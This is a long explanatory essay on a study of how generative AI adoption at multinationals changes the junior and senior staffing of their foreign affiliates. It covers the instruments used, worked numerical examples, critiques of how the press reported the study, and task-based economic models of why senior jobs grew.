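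Other researchers have used different instruments. Hampole and colleagues used the universities from which firms had historically recruited. *AI Diffusion Within Multinationals* (Calvino, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2026) used the number of AI research institutions within 50 kilometers of a site. A site near many of them was more likely to be among the first in its company to adopt AI, but it was also likely to be in a large, prosperous city. Calvino and colleagues therefore counted veterinary research institutions too. With both counts in the equation, the number of AI institutions still made a detectable difference and the number of veterinary institutions did not, so the instrument seems to reflect more than the general benefits of being near universities.

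The calculation itself is a division:

effect of adoption on junior share = effect of the instrument on junior share ÷ effect of the instrument on adoption

Economists call the denominator the first stage. Suppose that two years after companies adopt AI, the junior share at their foreign affiliates has fallen by 0.76 percentage points relative to control affiliates. Suppose also that the proportion of affiliates using AI has risen by 40 percentage points relative to the controls. Both figures are invented. Then:

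−0.76 ÷ 0.40 = −1.9 percentage points

The 0.76-point fall is an average over all the affiliates, but the company's decision changed AI use at only 40% of them. If the other 60% saw no effect, the average fall among that 40% must have been 1.9 points.

Business Standard's report doesn't make clear whether 1.9 points is a ratio of this kind or the plain gap between the two groups of affiliates. If it were the plain gap, and the groups' AI adoption rates differed by 40 points, the effect at affiliates that adopted AI because of the company would be 4.75 points.

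Dividing by a small first stage also magnifies errors. In Raymond and Dillon's study of GitHub Copilot, which uses the timing of software contract reviews as its instrument, the first stage is 20 percentage points after a year, so the division multiplies any error by five. Suppose a group-wide policy unrelated to AI lowers the junior share by 0.2 points. That adds 0.5 points to the estimated effect if the first stage is 40 points, 1 point if it is 20, and 4 points if it is 5.

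Before a company adopts AI, its decision has not changed anything at its affiliates, so there is no first-stage effect to divide by. The check that estimates are flat before adoption therefore has to use the unscaled gap in junior share.

### How AI spreads inside multinationals

Adoption elsewhere in the company can serve as the instrument only if AI spreads from one part of a multinational to another. Calvino and colleagues followed about 30,000 multinationals in 30 countries from 2016 to 2022, using a commercial database of the technology at each site. The study covered machine learning, in a period before most firms had any generative AI. Multinationals were more likely than domestic firms to use it. They typically tried it at a few sites before extending it to some of the others, and many companies that used it never had it at every site.

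National borders seem to have only slightly limited the spread of AI within companies. In a simple comparison, a site was 38 percentage points more likely to adopt AI if a sister site in another country had adopted it early. Being in the same country added only 6 points. Using proximity to AI research as an instrument raised the cross-border estimate to 71 points, and being in the same country made no clear difference. Sites that bought cloud computing from the same supplier influenced each other more, which suggests that AI spreads partly through shared computer systems. Calvino and colleagues call these estimates very preliminary, so their direction deserves more weight than their exact sizes.

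Generative AI may spread faster, since a head office can buy a chatbot subscription for every office at once. But giving employees access doesn't guarantee that they use it for their work. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. Many employees stopped at almost exactly 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. When the company lowered the target to 100, queries fell by 30%, and about 90% of the drop was in repeated or off-task queries. An affiliate like this counts as having adopted AI even though much of its work hasn't changed, so including it pulls the average effect toward zero.

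### Does the company affect its affiliates only through AI?

The ratio measures the effect of AI only if the company's adoption changes an affiliate's staffing through AI alone. No statistical test can prove this, but researchers can look for signs of other causes. The abstract reports no such checks, though abstracts rarely have room for them.

Global reorganizations could distort the comparison because companies often reorganize when they adopt AI. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. A reorganization carried out because of AI is arguably part of AI's effect, but one the company had planned anyway, perhaps after a merger, is not. One check would be to look for similar changes in the junior share at affiliates that never adopted AI, and among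 drivers, receptionists and others whose work AI hardly affects, since an unrelated reorganization would probably change it there too. Another would be to drop companies that merged or changed chief executive around the time they adopted AI. The abstract reports that senior employment shifted toward AI-exposed occupations, which a general reorganization would not obviously cause, though one centered on technology might.

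Companies can also move work between countries. If the German group transfers its junior bookkeeping from São Paulo to India, the junior share in São Paulo falls even though the group employs as many juniors as before. The junior share would then rise at affiliates in the countries that receive the work, so researchers should add up junior staff across the whole group. Raymond and Dillon looked for a shift of technical hiring to India after firms adopted Copilot and found none. If anything, hiring there slowed more than at headquarters.

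Since the 41-country result comes mainly from senior growth at foreign affiliates, it is at least as important to ask whether senior work has moved. A group that moved experienced engineers' jobs from an expensive headquarters to its foreign affiliates would show senior growth there without employing more senior people overall. A matching fall in senior staff at headquarters would indicate such a move.

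Shared demand shocks are harder to dismiss, because a company whose products are selling well everywhere may adopt AI and hire senior staff in all its offices. Exchange rates can have a similar effect. Kim, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Exchange Rate Transmission through Multinational Firms*, studied the sharp fall in the yen in 2021–22, which overlaps with the period of the 41-country data. Japanese companies' foreign affiliates that were more exposed to the exchange rate expanded and earned more, and their parent companies moved employment toward offices that handle sales and purchasing. A Japanese-owned and a German-owned office in São Paulo would have fared differently for this reason alone, and a fixed effect for Brazilian industries would not remove the difference. A fixed effect for each quarter in each headquarters country would remove the part of the difference that all Japanese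 groups shared.

If a single company's success explained the growth in senior jobs, its sales would have risen before it adopted AI, and every type of job would have grown, whether exposed to AI or not. This is probably the most serious rival explanation, since a successful company might add mostly senior staff anyway.

A group-wide hiring freeze could lower the junior share because juniors usually leave or move up faster than seniors do. If an office with 40 juniors and 60 seniors replaces nobody for a year and loses 10 juniors and 6 seniors, its junior share falls from 40% to 35.7%. But a freeze also reduces senior staff, so it doesn't fit a result that comes mainly from senior growth, unless many juniors were promoted. Raymond and Dillon tested for freezes by checking whether their instrument also affected hiring of non-technical professionals such as accountants, or technical hiring before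 Copilot existed, and found that it affected neither. The equivalent tests here would be to look at occupations with little exposure to AI, and to check whether an "effect" appears if companies are treated as having adopted AI in 2021.

Remote work is a less obvious candidate. *Organizational Technology Ladders* found that a 10-point rise in a firm's remote work raised the chance that it mentioned generative AI in any job posting by about 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 3.6%. If a company lets staff work from home in every country, its job postings may start to mention AI at about the same time as its affiliates become less willing to hire people who need in-person training. Researchers could check this by comparing AI-exposed occupations with unexposed ones that people can do from home just as easily, but few of these exist because most occupations suited to remote work are also exposed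 to AI.

AI itself can violate the assumption. If headquarters uses AI to produce reports that juniors in São Paulo used to write, those juniors may lose their jobs even though their own office hasn't adopted AI. The plain gap between affiliates would still correctly measure what happens abroad when a company adopts AI. But the ratio would overstate the effect at affiliates that use AI themselves, because it would attribute the whole change to them.

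### Whose jobs the estimate describes

An instrumented estimate applies only to compliers, the affiliates whose adoption depends on the instrument. The German group might own a software laboratory in Brazil that would have used AI whatever headquarters did, and a warehouse that wouldn't use it either way. Neither contributes to the ratio, and the compliers are more likely to be offices that share systems with headquarters, such as a regional finance department. AI might change the work of the laboratory or the warehouse differently.

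The estimate also leaves out headquarters, where multinationals tend to keep much of their senior management and research. The junior share could fall abroad while holding steady at home.

Small domestic firms differ even more from this group. They have no foreign parent to adopt AI for them, and fewer of them use it. Coyle and colleagues report that 24.3% of British firms with fewer than 10 employees had adopted AI, against 44.4% of those with 250 or more. AI may also affect small firms differently. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that adopters' employment fell behind its earlier path, but the gap came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. A study of multinationals' affiliates could miss that decline.

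Small firms may also get AI in a form that takes little effort to adopt. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied small sellers on a Chinese e-commerce platform that built generative AI into the software they already used to run their shops. Adoption raised their monthly sales by 51.6%, with the largest proportional gains at the smallest firms. These sellers spent less staff time on each order but had many more orders to handle, so it is hard to infer from a multinational's foreign office whether AI would increase or reduce their staffing.

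## Reading the size of the effects and the headlines about them

Bloomberg's report in Business Standard gives three main figures for companies that adopted AI: senior employment up 6.7%, junior employment down 3%, and the junior share down 1.9 percentage points. *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* compares adopters' affiliates with control affiliates, so these figures are almost certainly differences between the two groups, although they sound like changes in the adopters' own staff over time. The adopters' staff numbers may have moved quite differently.

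If the control affiliates added 6% to their juniors and 10% to their seniors, the same gaps would mean that adopters' affiliates added about 3% to their juniors (1.06 × 0.97 = 1.028) and 17% to their seniors. Junior employment would be "down 3%" relative to the control group, even though both groups employed more juniors than before. If the control affiliates instead lost 10% of their juniors and 5% of their seniors, adopters' affiliates would have lost almost 13% of their juniors and added about 1% to their seniors.

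Bloomberg also says the changes happened "over five years", roughly the length of the data. But ChatGPT came out almost two years into that period, so hardly any of the companies can have used generative AI for more than about three years and four months.

Even researchers' own summaries can blur this kind of comparison. On the cover of their Danish study, Bonin and colleagues write that adopters "reduced employment growth by 11 per cent" relative to other firms. Their abstract describes a much larger effect, with adopters having 11% fewer employees than they were on course to have. For a firm heading from 100 employees to 110, 11% less growth would mean ending with 109, while 11% fewer employees would mean ending with 98.

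### An affiliate of 1,000 people

To see what the three figures mean in people, assume that staffing at the control affiliates doesn't change, so that gaps and actual changes are the same. Take an affiliate with 1,000 employees, of whom 285 are junior and the other 715 senior. After adoption:

- juniors: 285 × 0.97 ≈ 276
- seniors: 715 × 1.067 ≈ 763
- total staff: 276 + 763 = 1,039
- junior share: 276 ÷ 1,039 ≈ 26.6%, down from 28.5%

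The affiliate has 9 fewer juniors and 48 more seniors. In an office of 50 with the same mix, the effect would be less than half a junior job and between two and three senior jobs, too small for anyone working there to notice as a trend.

If the affiliate had added the 48 seniors and kept all 285 juniors, its junior share would still have fallen to 27.2%. Senior growth alone accounts for about 1.3 points of the 1.9-point fall, which agrees with the abstract.

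That split hardly depends on the choice of 285. For small changes:

change in junior share ≈ s × (1 − s) × (junior growth − senior growth)

Here s is the junior share before the change. It multiplies both growth rates equally, so senior growth accounts for about 69% (6.7 ÷ 9.7) of the fall, whatever the starting share.

### Did total employment grow?

The change in total employment depends much more on juniors' starting share of staff, which neither the abstract nor Bloomberg's report gives. The example uses 285 juniors because that number makes the three published figures consistent with one another, but a starting share of about 73.5% does so equally well. The table applies the same percentage changes to affiliates of 1,000 people with different starting shares.

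| Starting junior share | Change in juniors | Change in seniors | Change in total staff | Fall in junior share (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28.5% | −9 | +48 | +39 | 1.9 |
| 40% | −12 | +40 | +28 | 2.3 |
| 60% | −18 | +27 | +9 | 2.3 |
| 73.5% | −22 | +18 | −4 | 1.9 |

Total staff grow by 6.7 − 9.7 × s percent, where s is the juniors' starting share of staff, so the total rises if that share is below about 69%. At 73.5% the total falls slightly, which doesn't fit the modest overall growth in the abstract. The lower solution is therefore more likely.

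The published figures are averages over many affiliates, so the middle rows can fit them even though a single affiliate with 40% or 60% juniors would show a fall of 2.3 points. If half the affiliates had 20% juniors and half had 60%, their junior shares would fall by 1.48 and 2.31 points, an average of 1.9, with an average starting share of 40% and total growth of 2.8%. An even mix of affiliates with 40% and 80% juniors also gives an average fall of 1.9 points, but total growth of 0.9%. All of this growth would count as modest, though the largest figure in the table is more than four times the smallest positive one.

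Earlier studies suggest a plausible range for the starting share of junior staff. At the American adopters that Hosseini and Lichtinger studied, juniors were 41% of staff. Klein Teeselink's British study may have used an even broader definition of junior. According to King's College London, almost all the jobs lost at highly exposed firms were junior. If all of them were, the falls of 4.5% in total employment and 5.8% in junior employment imply that juniors were about 78% of staff (4.5 ÷ 5.8). This is a rough inference from two averages, but it is a reason not to treat 28.5% as the likely share in the 41-country data. The growth in total employment depends on the paper's actual starting share, which is worth checking before repeating any figure for overall growth.

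### The missing margins of error

The abstract and Bloomberg's report also give no standard errors or confidence intervals. Without the full paper, readers can judge how precise the estimates are only from the authors' wording, which is firmer for the junior share than for total employment.

The effect on the junior share could be clearer than the effect on total employment for a statistical reason. If an office wins a large contract and increases its junior and senior staff by 10% each, its total staff also grows by 10%, but its junior share doesn't change. Chance events like this make estimates of total employment less precise and mostly cancel out of the share.

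An invented standard error of 2 percentage points for both groups shows how the results could differ in strength:

- Senior employment: 6.7% ± 3.9, or a rise of between 2.8% and 10.6%.
- Junior employment: −3% ± 3.9, or anything from a fall of 6.9% to a rise of 0.9%.
- Total employment in the affiliate with 285 juniors: 3.9% with a margin of up to 3.9 points, if the errors for juniors and seniors go in the same direction. The range would run from about zero to just under 8%.

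In this example, the growth in seniors is clear, the growth in total staff is borderline, and the fall in juniors could be zero. The real margins of error could be narrower. Bloomberg quotes a sentence from the paper about "junior employment losses", so Chandar and Klein Teeselink evidently believe junior employment did fall. But in their abstract they say only that the junior share fell, and they play down the role of any fall in junior numbers.

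The standard error for junior employment is therefore the most useful to look up. If the margin of error around the estimate excludes zero, affiliates of AI adopters employed fewer juniors than they would have without AI. If it includes zero, it is safer to conclude that senior employment rose while junior employment stayed about the same.

### Computer and mathematical roles

Bloomberg also reports that employment in computer and mathematical roles rose by 0.8 percentage points at adopters. These roles are among the most exposed to AI, so the result could help show whether adopters want more or less of the work that AI can do. But Bloomberg doesn't say what total the percentage is based on.

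Percentage points measure changes in a share, not in a number of employees, so the figure probably means that these roles became a larger share of staff. If they made up 100 of the 1,000 jobs at the affiliate in the worked example, their share would rise from 10% to 10.8%. With total staff at 1,039, they would then hold about 112 jobs, an increase of 12%.

If Bloomberg meant a rise of 0.8% in the number of computer and mathematical jobs, the affiliate would have gained less than one such job. Because total staff grew by 3.9%, the share of these jobs would have fallen from 10% to 9.7%. Adopters would then be shifting away from this exposed work, not toward it as the other reading implies. The other reading is more likely given the unit, but the number is weak evidence until someone checks it against the paper.

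On either reading, the figure is weak evidence of how easy it is to get such a job. Bloomberg reports that these roles also shifted toward senior staff, so the number of juniors in them may have fallen even as the total grew. Hiring can also fall without much change in the number employed, as Raymond and Dillon found for technical staff at firms that adopted GitHub Copilot.

### How the headlines describe the result

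King's College London headlined its notice "AI adoption linked to increase in employment globally". "Linked to" is cautious, since the study is designed to find effects and not just links. The rest of the headline goes further than the evidence, because it leads with overall growth, a result described in the study as only suggestive. "Globally" can also lead readers to think of employment in the world as a whole, which firm-level results do not establish.

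A year earlier, the same university had announced that British firms with highly exposed workforces were cutting jobs. That study measured exposure to AI rather than adoption, so anyone who saw only the two announcements could wrongly conclude that AI had stopped destroying jobs and started creating them. In both studies, juniors did worse than seniors.

Below the headline, King's describes the senior growth as coming "at the expense of juniors". If this refers to shares, it is true by definition, because shares add up to 100% and one group can gain only if another loses. Indeed's Hiring Lab used a similar phrase in July 2026, when it reported that the senior share of tech job postings had grown by 9 percentage points while the mid-level share had fallen by 7.7, which left only about 1.3 points of the loss to entry-level postings. With only two categories, the same change would appear as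 a loss of about 1.3 points for juniors if mid-level jobs counted as senior, and 9 points if they counted as junior.

If "at the expense of" refers to numbers of people, its accuracy depends on the starting share of juniors. In the affiliate with 285 juniors, seniors gain more than five jobs for each one juniors lose, so most of the new senior jobs can't have replaced junior ones. With 600 juniors, seniors gain 27 jobs while juniors lose 18, and the phrase seems much more reasonable.

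Many readers will probably take the phrase to mean that firms replaced juniors with seniors, which staff counts alone cannot show. The first affiliate's entire drop in junior staff could have come from promoting nine juniors and not refilling their posts. Those nine people would be better off, and the people who might have been hired to replace them would lose out.

Bloomberg opens more accurately, saying that companies using AI are adding more jobs than those that aren't. This keeps the comparison between two groups, but it still states the overall growth as a fact and doesn't mention that the study compares the companies' foreign affiliates. Bloomberg's next paragraph drops the comparison and presents the 6.7% and 3% as changes over five years. The Business Standard headline, "AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles", also turns a result about how many people work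 at a firm into one about recruitment. Its emphasis on senior roles is sound, since the junior share changes mainly because of senior growth.

The report also mentions the 19% gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found for young Americans in exposed occupations. This gap and the 3% fall in junior employment measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the 3% fall is small.

The abstract is less dramatic than any of the headlines. It indicates that foreign affiliates of companies that adopted generative AI have a smaller share of junior staff than similar affiliates of other companies, mainly because they employ more senior people. They may also employ slightly more people overall.

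### What happened after March 2026

The size of the effect also depends on how long after adoption the researchers measure it. If the gap in senior employment grew steadily from zero and 6.7% is its average over the whole period, the gap at the end would be about 13%. If 6.7% is the gap at the end, the average would be a little over 3%. Bloomberg's report doesn't make clear which it is.

Effects on employment can build up over time. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that adopters were 6% behind their earlier path after two years and 11% behind by late 2025. That gap is in the opposite direction from the 41-country result, but it nearly doubled in less than a year. The 41-country figures stop in March 2026, so they are already too small if the gaps between affiliates are still growing, but they may be close to final if companies reorganize once and then settle down.

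Only the earliest adopters can help decide between these possibilities. A company that adopted AI in early 2023 provides about three years of evidence, while one that adopted it in mid-2025 provides about nine months. Few American firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample had adopted AI before 2023. If the same is true of the 41-country sample, its long-run estimates come from a small and probably unusual group of firms.

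Those early adopters also began with much weaker AI than companies can buy now. The study's average combines firms that used the first chatbots in 2023 with firms that started with the far more capable systems of 2025, so it might understate current AI's effect on staffing even if each firm adjusts quickly. Separate estimates by adoption year would help show whether it does, though later adopters may differ in other ways too.

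The data also end before the summer and autumn of 2026, when employers in many countries take on that year's graduates. A company's decision in the spring to hire fewer of them would not appear in the March count.

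## Explaining why senior jobs grew and junior jobs did not

Staff counts show only AI's net effect on demand for each type of worker. The model in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* splits that effect into the productivity effect, which is the same across the firm, and the change in task content, which differs between juniors and seniors.

The idea comes from the task models of the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Pascual Restrepo, which treat production as a list of tasks, each done by whichever worker or machine can do it most cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of tasks to machines the displacement effect and the arrival of new tasks that suit people the reinstatement effect. In their framework, automation always lowers workers' share of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), but demand for workers can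 still rise if productivity grows enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why American employment had grown more slowly over three decades. Chandar and Klein Teeselink make a similar split inside firms, separately for each type of worker.

### The decomposition in numbers

The abstract gives no equations, but a simple model of this kind starts from what a firm spends on each type of worker:

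wₖLₖ = sₖR

- k is the type of worker, J for juniors or S for seniors.
- Lₖ is the number of workers of that type the firm employs.
- wₖ is what each of them costs.
- R is the firm's value added.
- sₖ is the share of R that goes to workers of type k. In the simplest task models it equals the share of the firm's tasks that they do, so it measures their task content.

If adoption doesn't change pay, the change in employment is:

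Δln Lₖ = p + tₖ

Here Δln means the change in the natural logarithm, p is the change in ln R, and tₖ is the change in ln sₖ. The productivity effect p has no subscript because it is the same for juniors and seniors.

Suppose a firm has 100 equally valuable tasks and juniors do 30 of them. AI takes over 3 of those 30, and the firm's value added grows by 4%. Juniors' share of tasks falls by 10%, from 30% to 27%. Demand for juniors is therefore 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 of what it was, a fall of 6.4%. Demand for seniors, whose tasks haven't changed, rises by 4%.

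Economists use logarithms here because percentage changes multiply, while changes in logarithms simply add up. Multiplied by 100, they are called log points, and for small changes they are close to percentages. The reported 6.7% rise in senior employment is 6.5 log points, and the 3% fall in junior employment is −3.0. This gives two equations:

- seniors: 6.5 = p + t_S
- juniors: −3.0 = p + t_J

Subtracting one equation from the other removes p and leaves t_S − t_J = 9.5. Seniors' task content therefore rose by 9.5 log points, or about 10%, relative to juniors', whatever the productivity effect was. This figure is the rise in the number of seniors per junior, interpreted through the model, so it is not additional evidence for that interpretation.

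The two equations contain three unknowns, so they do not determine how much seniors gained and juniors lost. The table shows three of the many solutions, in log points.

| Productivity effect | Change in seniors' task content | Change in juniors' task content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +6.5 | −3.0 |
| 2 | +4.5 | −5.0 |
| 6.5 | 0 | −9.5 |

Different productivity effects could produce identical staff counts. If the effect is zero, AI mostly adds to the work seniors do. If it is 2, juniors lose slightly more work than seniors gain. If it is 6.5, juniors lose almost a tenth of their work and seniors gain none, so the number of seniors grows only because the firm grows.

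### Finding the productivity effect

The abstract reports "suggestive evidence of modest productivity gains", so Chandar and Klein Teeselink must have estimated p using some further data or assumption that the abstract doesn't name. Value added at each affiliate would measure p directly, but it is hard to obtain for thousands of foreign offices.

They could instead assume that AI leaves some people's tasks unchanged, most obviously those of workers in occupations with little exposure, such as drivers or maintenance staff. If so, any change in the number of these workers must come from the productivity effect. The invented figures below, in log points, assume that half of each group works in exposed occupations.

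| | Exposed occupations | Other occupations | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seniors | +11 | +2 | +6.5 |
| Juniors | −8 | +2 | −3.0 |

The productivity effect here is 2. In exposed occupations, task content has therefore risen by 9 for seniors and fallen by 10 for juniors.

This method can be checked against the other occupations, where junior and senior employment should change by the same amount. If senior employment there grew by 5 log points and junior employment fell by 2, something besides AI's effect on tasks would be favoring seniors, perhaps a reorganization. If it favored seniors by the same amount in exposed occupations, it would explain 7 of the 9.5 points.

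The assumption could also fail because the number of support staff doesn't always grow in line with the business. An office that wins 10% more work rarely needs 10% more receptionists. The estimate of p would then be too low, and so would the estimate of how much work juniors had lost. Both estimates would be too high if adopters' products happened to be selling well, because the model would count the resulting growth as a productivity gain from AI.

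### Why an exposed occupation can grow

According to the abstract, senior employment shifted toward AI-exposed occupations, while the "point estimates suggest" that junior employment shifted away from them. Since senior employment grew by 6.7% overall, this shift means that the number of seniors in exposed occupations grew by more than that. By the same reasoning, the number of juniors in them fell by more than 3%, if the point estimates are right.

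The growth in senior jobs is more informative than the totals, because a general reorganization would not obviously cause it. It also contradicts the simple view that AI reduces employment wherever it can do people's tasks.

The model of Hampole and colleagues may explain why senior jobs grew and junior jobs did not. In it, demand for an occupation falls with the average exposure of its tasks to AI, but it falls less, or even rises, if the exposure is concentrated in a few tasks, because workers can then put their effort into the others. Suppose a lead analyst and a trainee each have ten equally long tasks, and AI can do 30% of either job. For the lead analyst, it does three tasks completely, which frees more than a day a week for advising clients and planning projects. For the trainee, it does 30% of every task, which leaves no task untouched by AI for the trainee to concentrate on. Both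 jobs would have the same exposure score. Researchers could use existing task-level scores to check whether senior jobs really have more concentrated exposure.

Chandar and Klein Teeselink call AI "labor saving for junior workers and labor expanding for seniors in exposed occupations", according to Bloomberg's report in Business Standard. "Labor saving" means firms want fewer of those workers, and "labor expanding" means they want more. The claim about seniors covers only occupations exposed to AI.

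"Labor-augmenting" sounds similar to "labor expanding" but describes how a technology works, not what happens to employment. A technology is labor-augmenting if it has the same effect on output as extra workers would:

output = F(A × L)

L is the number of workers, A is how much work each one can do, and F is the function that turns work into output. If AI raises A from 1 to 1.25, 80 people can do what 100 did before. A firm with 100 workers then needs only 80 if its amount of work is fixed, but 120 if it can sell 50% more. The same labor-augmenting technology can therefore be labor saving in one firm and labor expanding in another. A technology can also be labor expanding without augmenting anyone, for example if a firm has to hire people to correct the technology's mistakes.

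Brynjolfsson and colleagues use "augment" more loosely, to mean that AI helps people do a task instead of doing it for them. They report that the fall in young Americans' employment was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augmenting it.

### Why help for novices may not create jobs for them

Firms that adopt AI employ relatively fewer junior workers, even though AI helps beginners most in many experiments. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a study of customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, with the largest gains for novices. They also cite similar results for writing, consulting and programming. If AI makes junior employees better value for money, one might expect adopters to hire more of them.

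The difference may be partly because AI helps novices less consistently than the best-known experiments suggest. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2025), reports mixed results for complex tasks. How a firm uses AI also matters. *The impact of GenAI on jobs and work organization*, a research brief, contrasts the customer-support study with one in telemarketing, where AI found potential customers and people then tried to persuade them. Skilled agents did better, but the arrangement could leave weaker agents with a higher proportion of difficult cases. Junior workers are in a similar position when their employers automate the easier parts of their jobs.

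Experiments also give everyone in the treatment group access to AI and a task to use it on. Imas points out in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that actual use is concentrated among higher-skilled and higher-income people. Suppose AI saves juniors 30% of their time when they use it and seniors only 15%. If juniors use it for 10% of their work and seniors for 40%, juniors save 3% of their time overall and seniors save 6%.

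Hosseini and Lichtinger offer an answer that works even if AI really does help novices more. They arrange a firm's tasks in order of complexity, from 0 for the simplest to 1 for the most complex. Seniors' advantage over juniors grows with complexity, so the firm gives juniors every task below a cutoff, x̂, and seniors the rest. AI then changes two things:

- It takes over the simplest tasks, from 0 up to a point α that lies below x̂, so all the automated tasks had belonged to juniors.
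- It makes people more productive at the remaining tasks, juniors by a proportion δ_J and seniors by δ_S. In line with the experiments, δ_J is at least as large as δ_S.

Because juniors have improved more, the firm may give them some tasks that seniors used to do, and the cutoff moves up to x̂′. The change in demand for juniors is the sum of three effects:

- Displacement is the loss of the work between 0 and α. It always reduces demand for juniors. Experiments cannot detect it, because they give people a task and measure how well they do it.
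- The productivity effect is the change in how many juniors the firm needs for the tasks it leaves with them, between α and x̂.
- Reallocation is the extra work between x̂ and x̂′ that juniors take over from seniors. It can only raise demand for juniors.

Hosseini and Lichtinger's productivity effect is not the one in the 41-country paper. Chandar and Klein Teeselink mean the effect on demand for everyone when AI makes the whole firm more productive. Hosseini and Lichtinger hold the firm's output fixed and ask how many people each remaining task requires, which is usually fewer than before. For a task that stays with juniors:

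labor after adoption ÷ labor before = ρ × (1 + δ_J)^(σ − 1)

The factor ρ is at most 1, and it falls as AI lowers the firm's overall costs. The symbol σ measures how easily the firm can do more of one task and less of another. An accounting office that prepares tax returns can't make up for missing calculations by filing more forms, so its σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI makes juniors 30% more productive, the second factor is 1.3^(−0.5) ≈ 0.88. The office then needs at least 12% fewer juniors for that task, because they finish sooner and it has no use for extra calculations. If σ were 2, the second factor would be 1.3, and the office might want more juniors on the task.

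A hypothetical firm shows how the effects combine when σ is 1. The firm has 100 tasks. Juniors do the 40 simplest, with one junior on each, and seniors do the other 60. AI takes over ten tasks, two tasks pass from seniors to juniors, and lower costs reduce the labor needed for each remaining task by 5%.

- displacement: −10 juniors
- productivity effect: 30 × −0.05 = −1.5 juniors
- reallocation: 2 × 0.95 = +1.9 juniors

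The firm now needs about 30 juniors instead of 40. But AI has made those juniors more productive, and they do some work that only seniors used to do.

The framework therefore explains the puzzle about novices but not the growth in senior jobs. Seniors in the example do 58 tasks instead of 60, with 5% less labor on each, so the firm needs 8% fewer seniors. Demand for seniors cannot rise as long as output is fixed and σ is no higher than 1. This mattered less for Hosseini and Lichtinger, whose American data showed no break in the trend of senior employment. They note that growth in a firm's output could explain flat or rising senior employment, but their framework does not include output growth.

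If the invented firm's output also grows by 20%, it needs 36 or 37 juniors, about 9% fewer than at the start, and 10% more seniors. This matches the pattern in the 41-country study, even though AI creates no senior tasks in the example. But the firm's costs fall by only 5%, and few firms could sell 20% more by cutting their prices that much.

Under the decomposition, if seniors gained no task content, the productivity effect must be at least 6.5 log points, which is hard to call "modest". If the productivity effect is smaller, senior work accounts for a larger share of the firm's spending. This could be because other work has become cheaper while the firm still needs its seniors, or because seniors have new work to do.

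Senior staff shifted toward occupations exposed to AI, which suggests that firms had new work for them. If firms were only growing, they would have added senior staff in every occupation. AI's help with existing work would, if anything, have reduced the number of senior staff needed in exposed occupations.

Other research fits well with the idea that AI displaces junior workers. Raymond and Dillon found that among firms that adopted GitHub Copilot because of a contract review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%. Hiring of experienced software engineers did not change, and hiring for other junior technical roles showed no clear change. Adoption cut the share of junior technical hires going into roles that consisted largely of writing code from 72% before the tool's launch to 52%. This suggests that the firms cut junior hiring mainly for work that the software could do.

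### Do firms need seniors to check AI's work?

AI can produce a contract or a computer program in minutes, but someone still has to check whether it is correct. If checking takes experience, using AI for drafting could increase demand for senior workers and reduce demand for the junior workers who used to write the drafts.

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, builds a model around this distinction. Execution means producing a first version of something, and evaluation means judging whether it is fit for use. The share of output that a firm manages to check, up to a maximum of 100%, is:

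share checked = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κG)

- m is the share that software can check automatically.
- V is the number of hours that qualified people have for checking.
- κ is the number of hours each item takes to check.
- G is the number of items.

In Gan's example, software checks 20% of the output and people have time to check half of the rest, so the firm checks 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If AI doubles the number of items, the share checked falls to 40%. Gan treats V, the amount people have time to check, as fixed in the short run. To get back to 60%, a firm would have to double V by hiring people or taking them off other work. If seniors spent a tenth of their time on checking, doubling V would take 10% more senior hours. So even if AI's output less than doubled, the extra checking could account for a 6.7% rise in senior employment.

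Software companies show signs of this pressure. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analyzed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, which can carry out programming tasks on their own, code reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. But the gains in coding productivity did not fully carry over into output or employment. A shortage of reviewers can slow a firm down without leading it to hire more of them.

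Evidence from across occupations is weaker. Gan scored more than 19,000 task descriptions from American occupations for how much execution they involve. Employment grew more slowly in white-collar occupations with a lot of execution, but this had been true in every period since 2012, and the pattern did not change after ChatGPT appeared. A test of whether AI had affected entry-age workers more found no evidence that it had, though the test used data on employment, not hiring.

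The same job may also now require more expertise. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that AI will change the value of expertise as well as eliminate some jobs. If AI does the easy parts of an occupation, the remaining work may be too hard for a beginner, and the firm may hire someone more senior instead. At the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied, newly hired experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years of potential experience after AI adoption and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. Hiring also shifted toward people who already worked at the firm, which would make sense if the job is to judge whether new code fits the company's own systems. Among junior software engineers, however, the education and experience of new hires didn't detectably change.

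### Specialists and expectations

Some of the new senior employees may be there to install AI. A firm that adopts it needs people, most of them experienced, to choose a system, connect it to company data and train the staff. Many would work in computing, which is among the occupations most exposed to AI, so this could also explain the shift toward exposed occupations. The growth in senior jobs would then be a much less interesting result, because it could happen whether or not AI changed anyone else's work.

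The size of the affiliate helps distinguish installation from checking as explanations for the growth in senior jobs. Installation adds a few specialists, who noticeably raise the senior count only at a small office. Checking grows with the amount of work, so it should raise the senior count by a similar percentage at offices of any size. Adding specialists for installation would also lower juniors' share of jobs, but it wouldn't reduce the number of juniors. If that number fell, there must also have been another cause.

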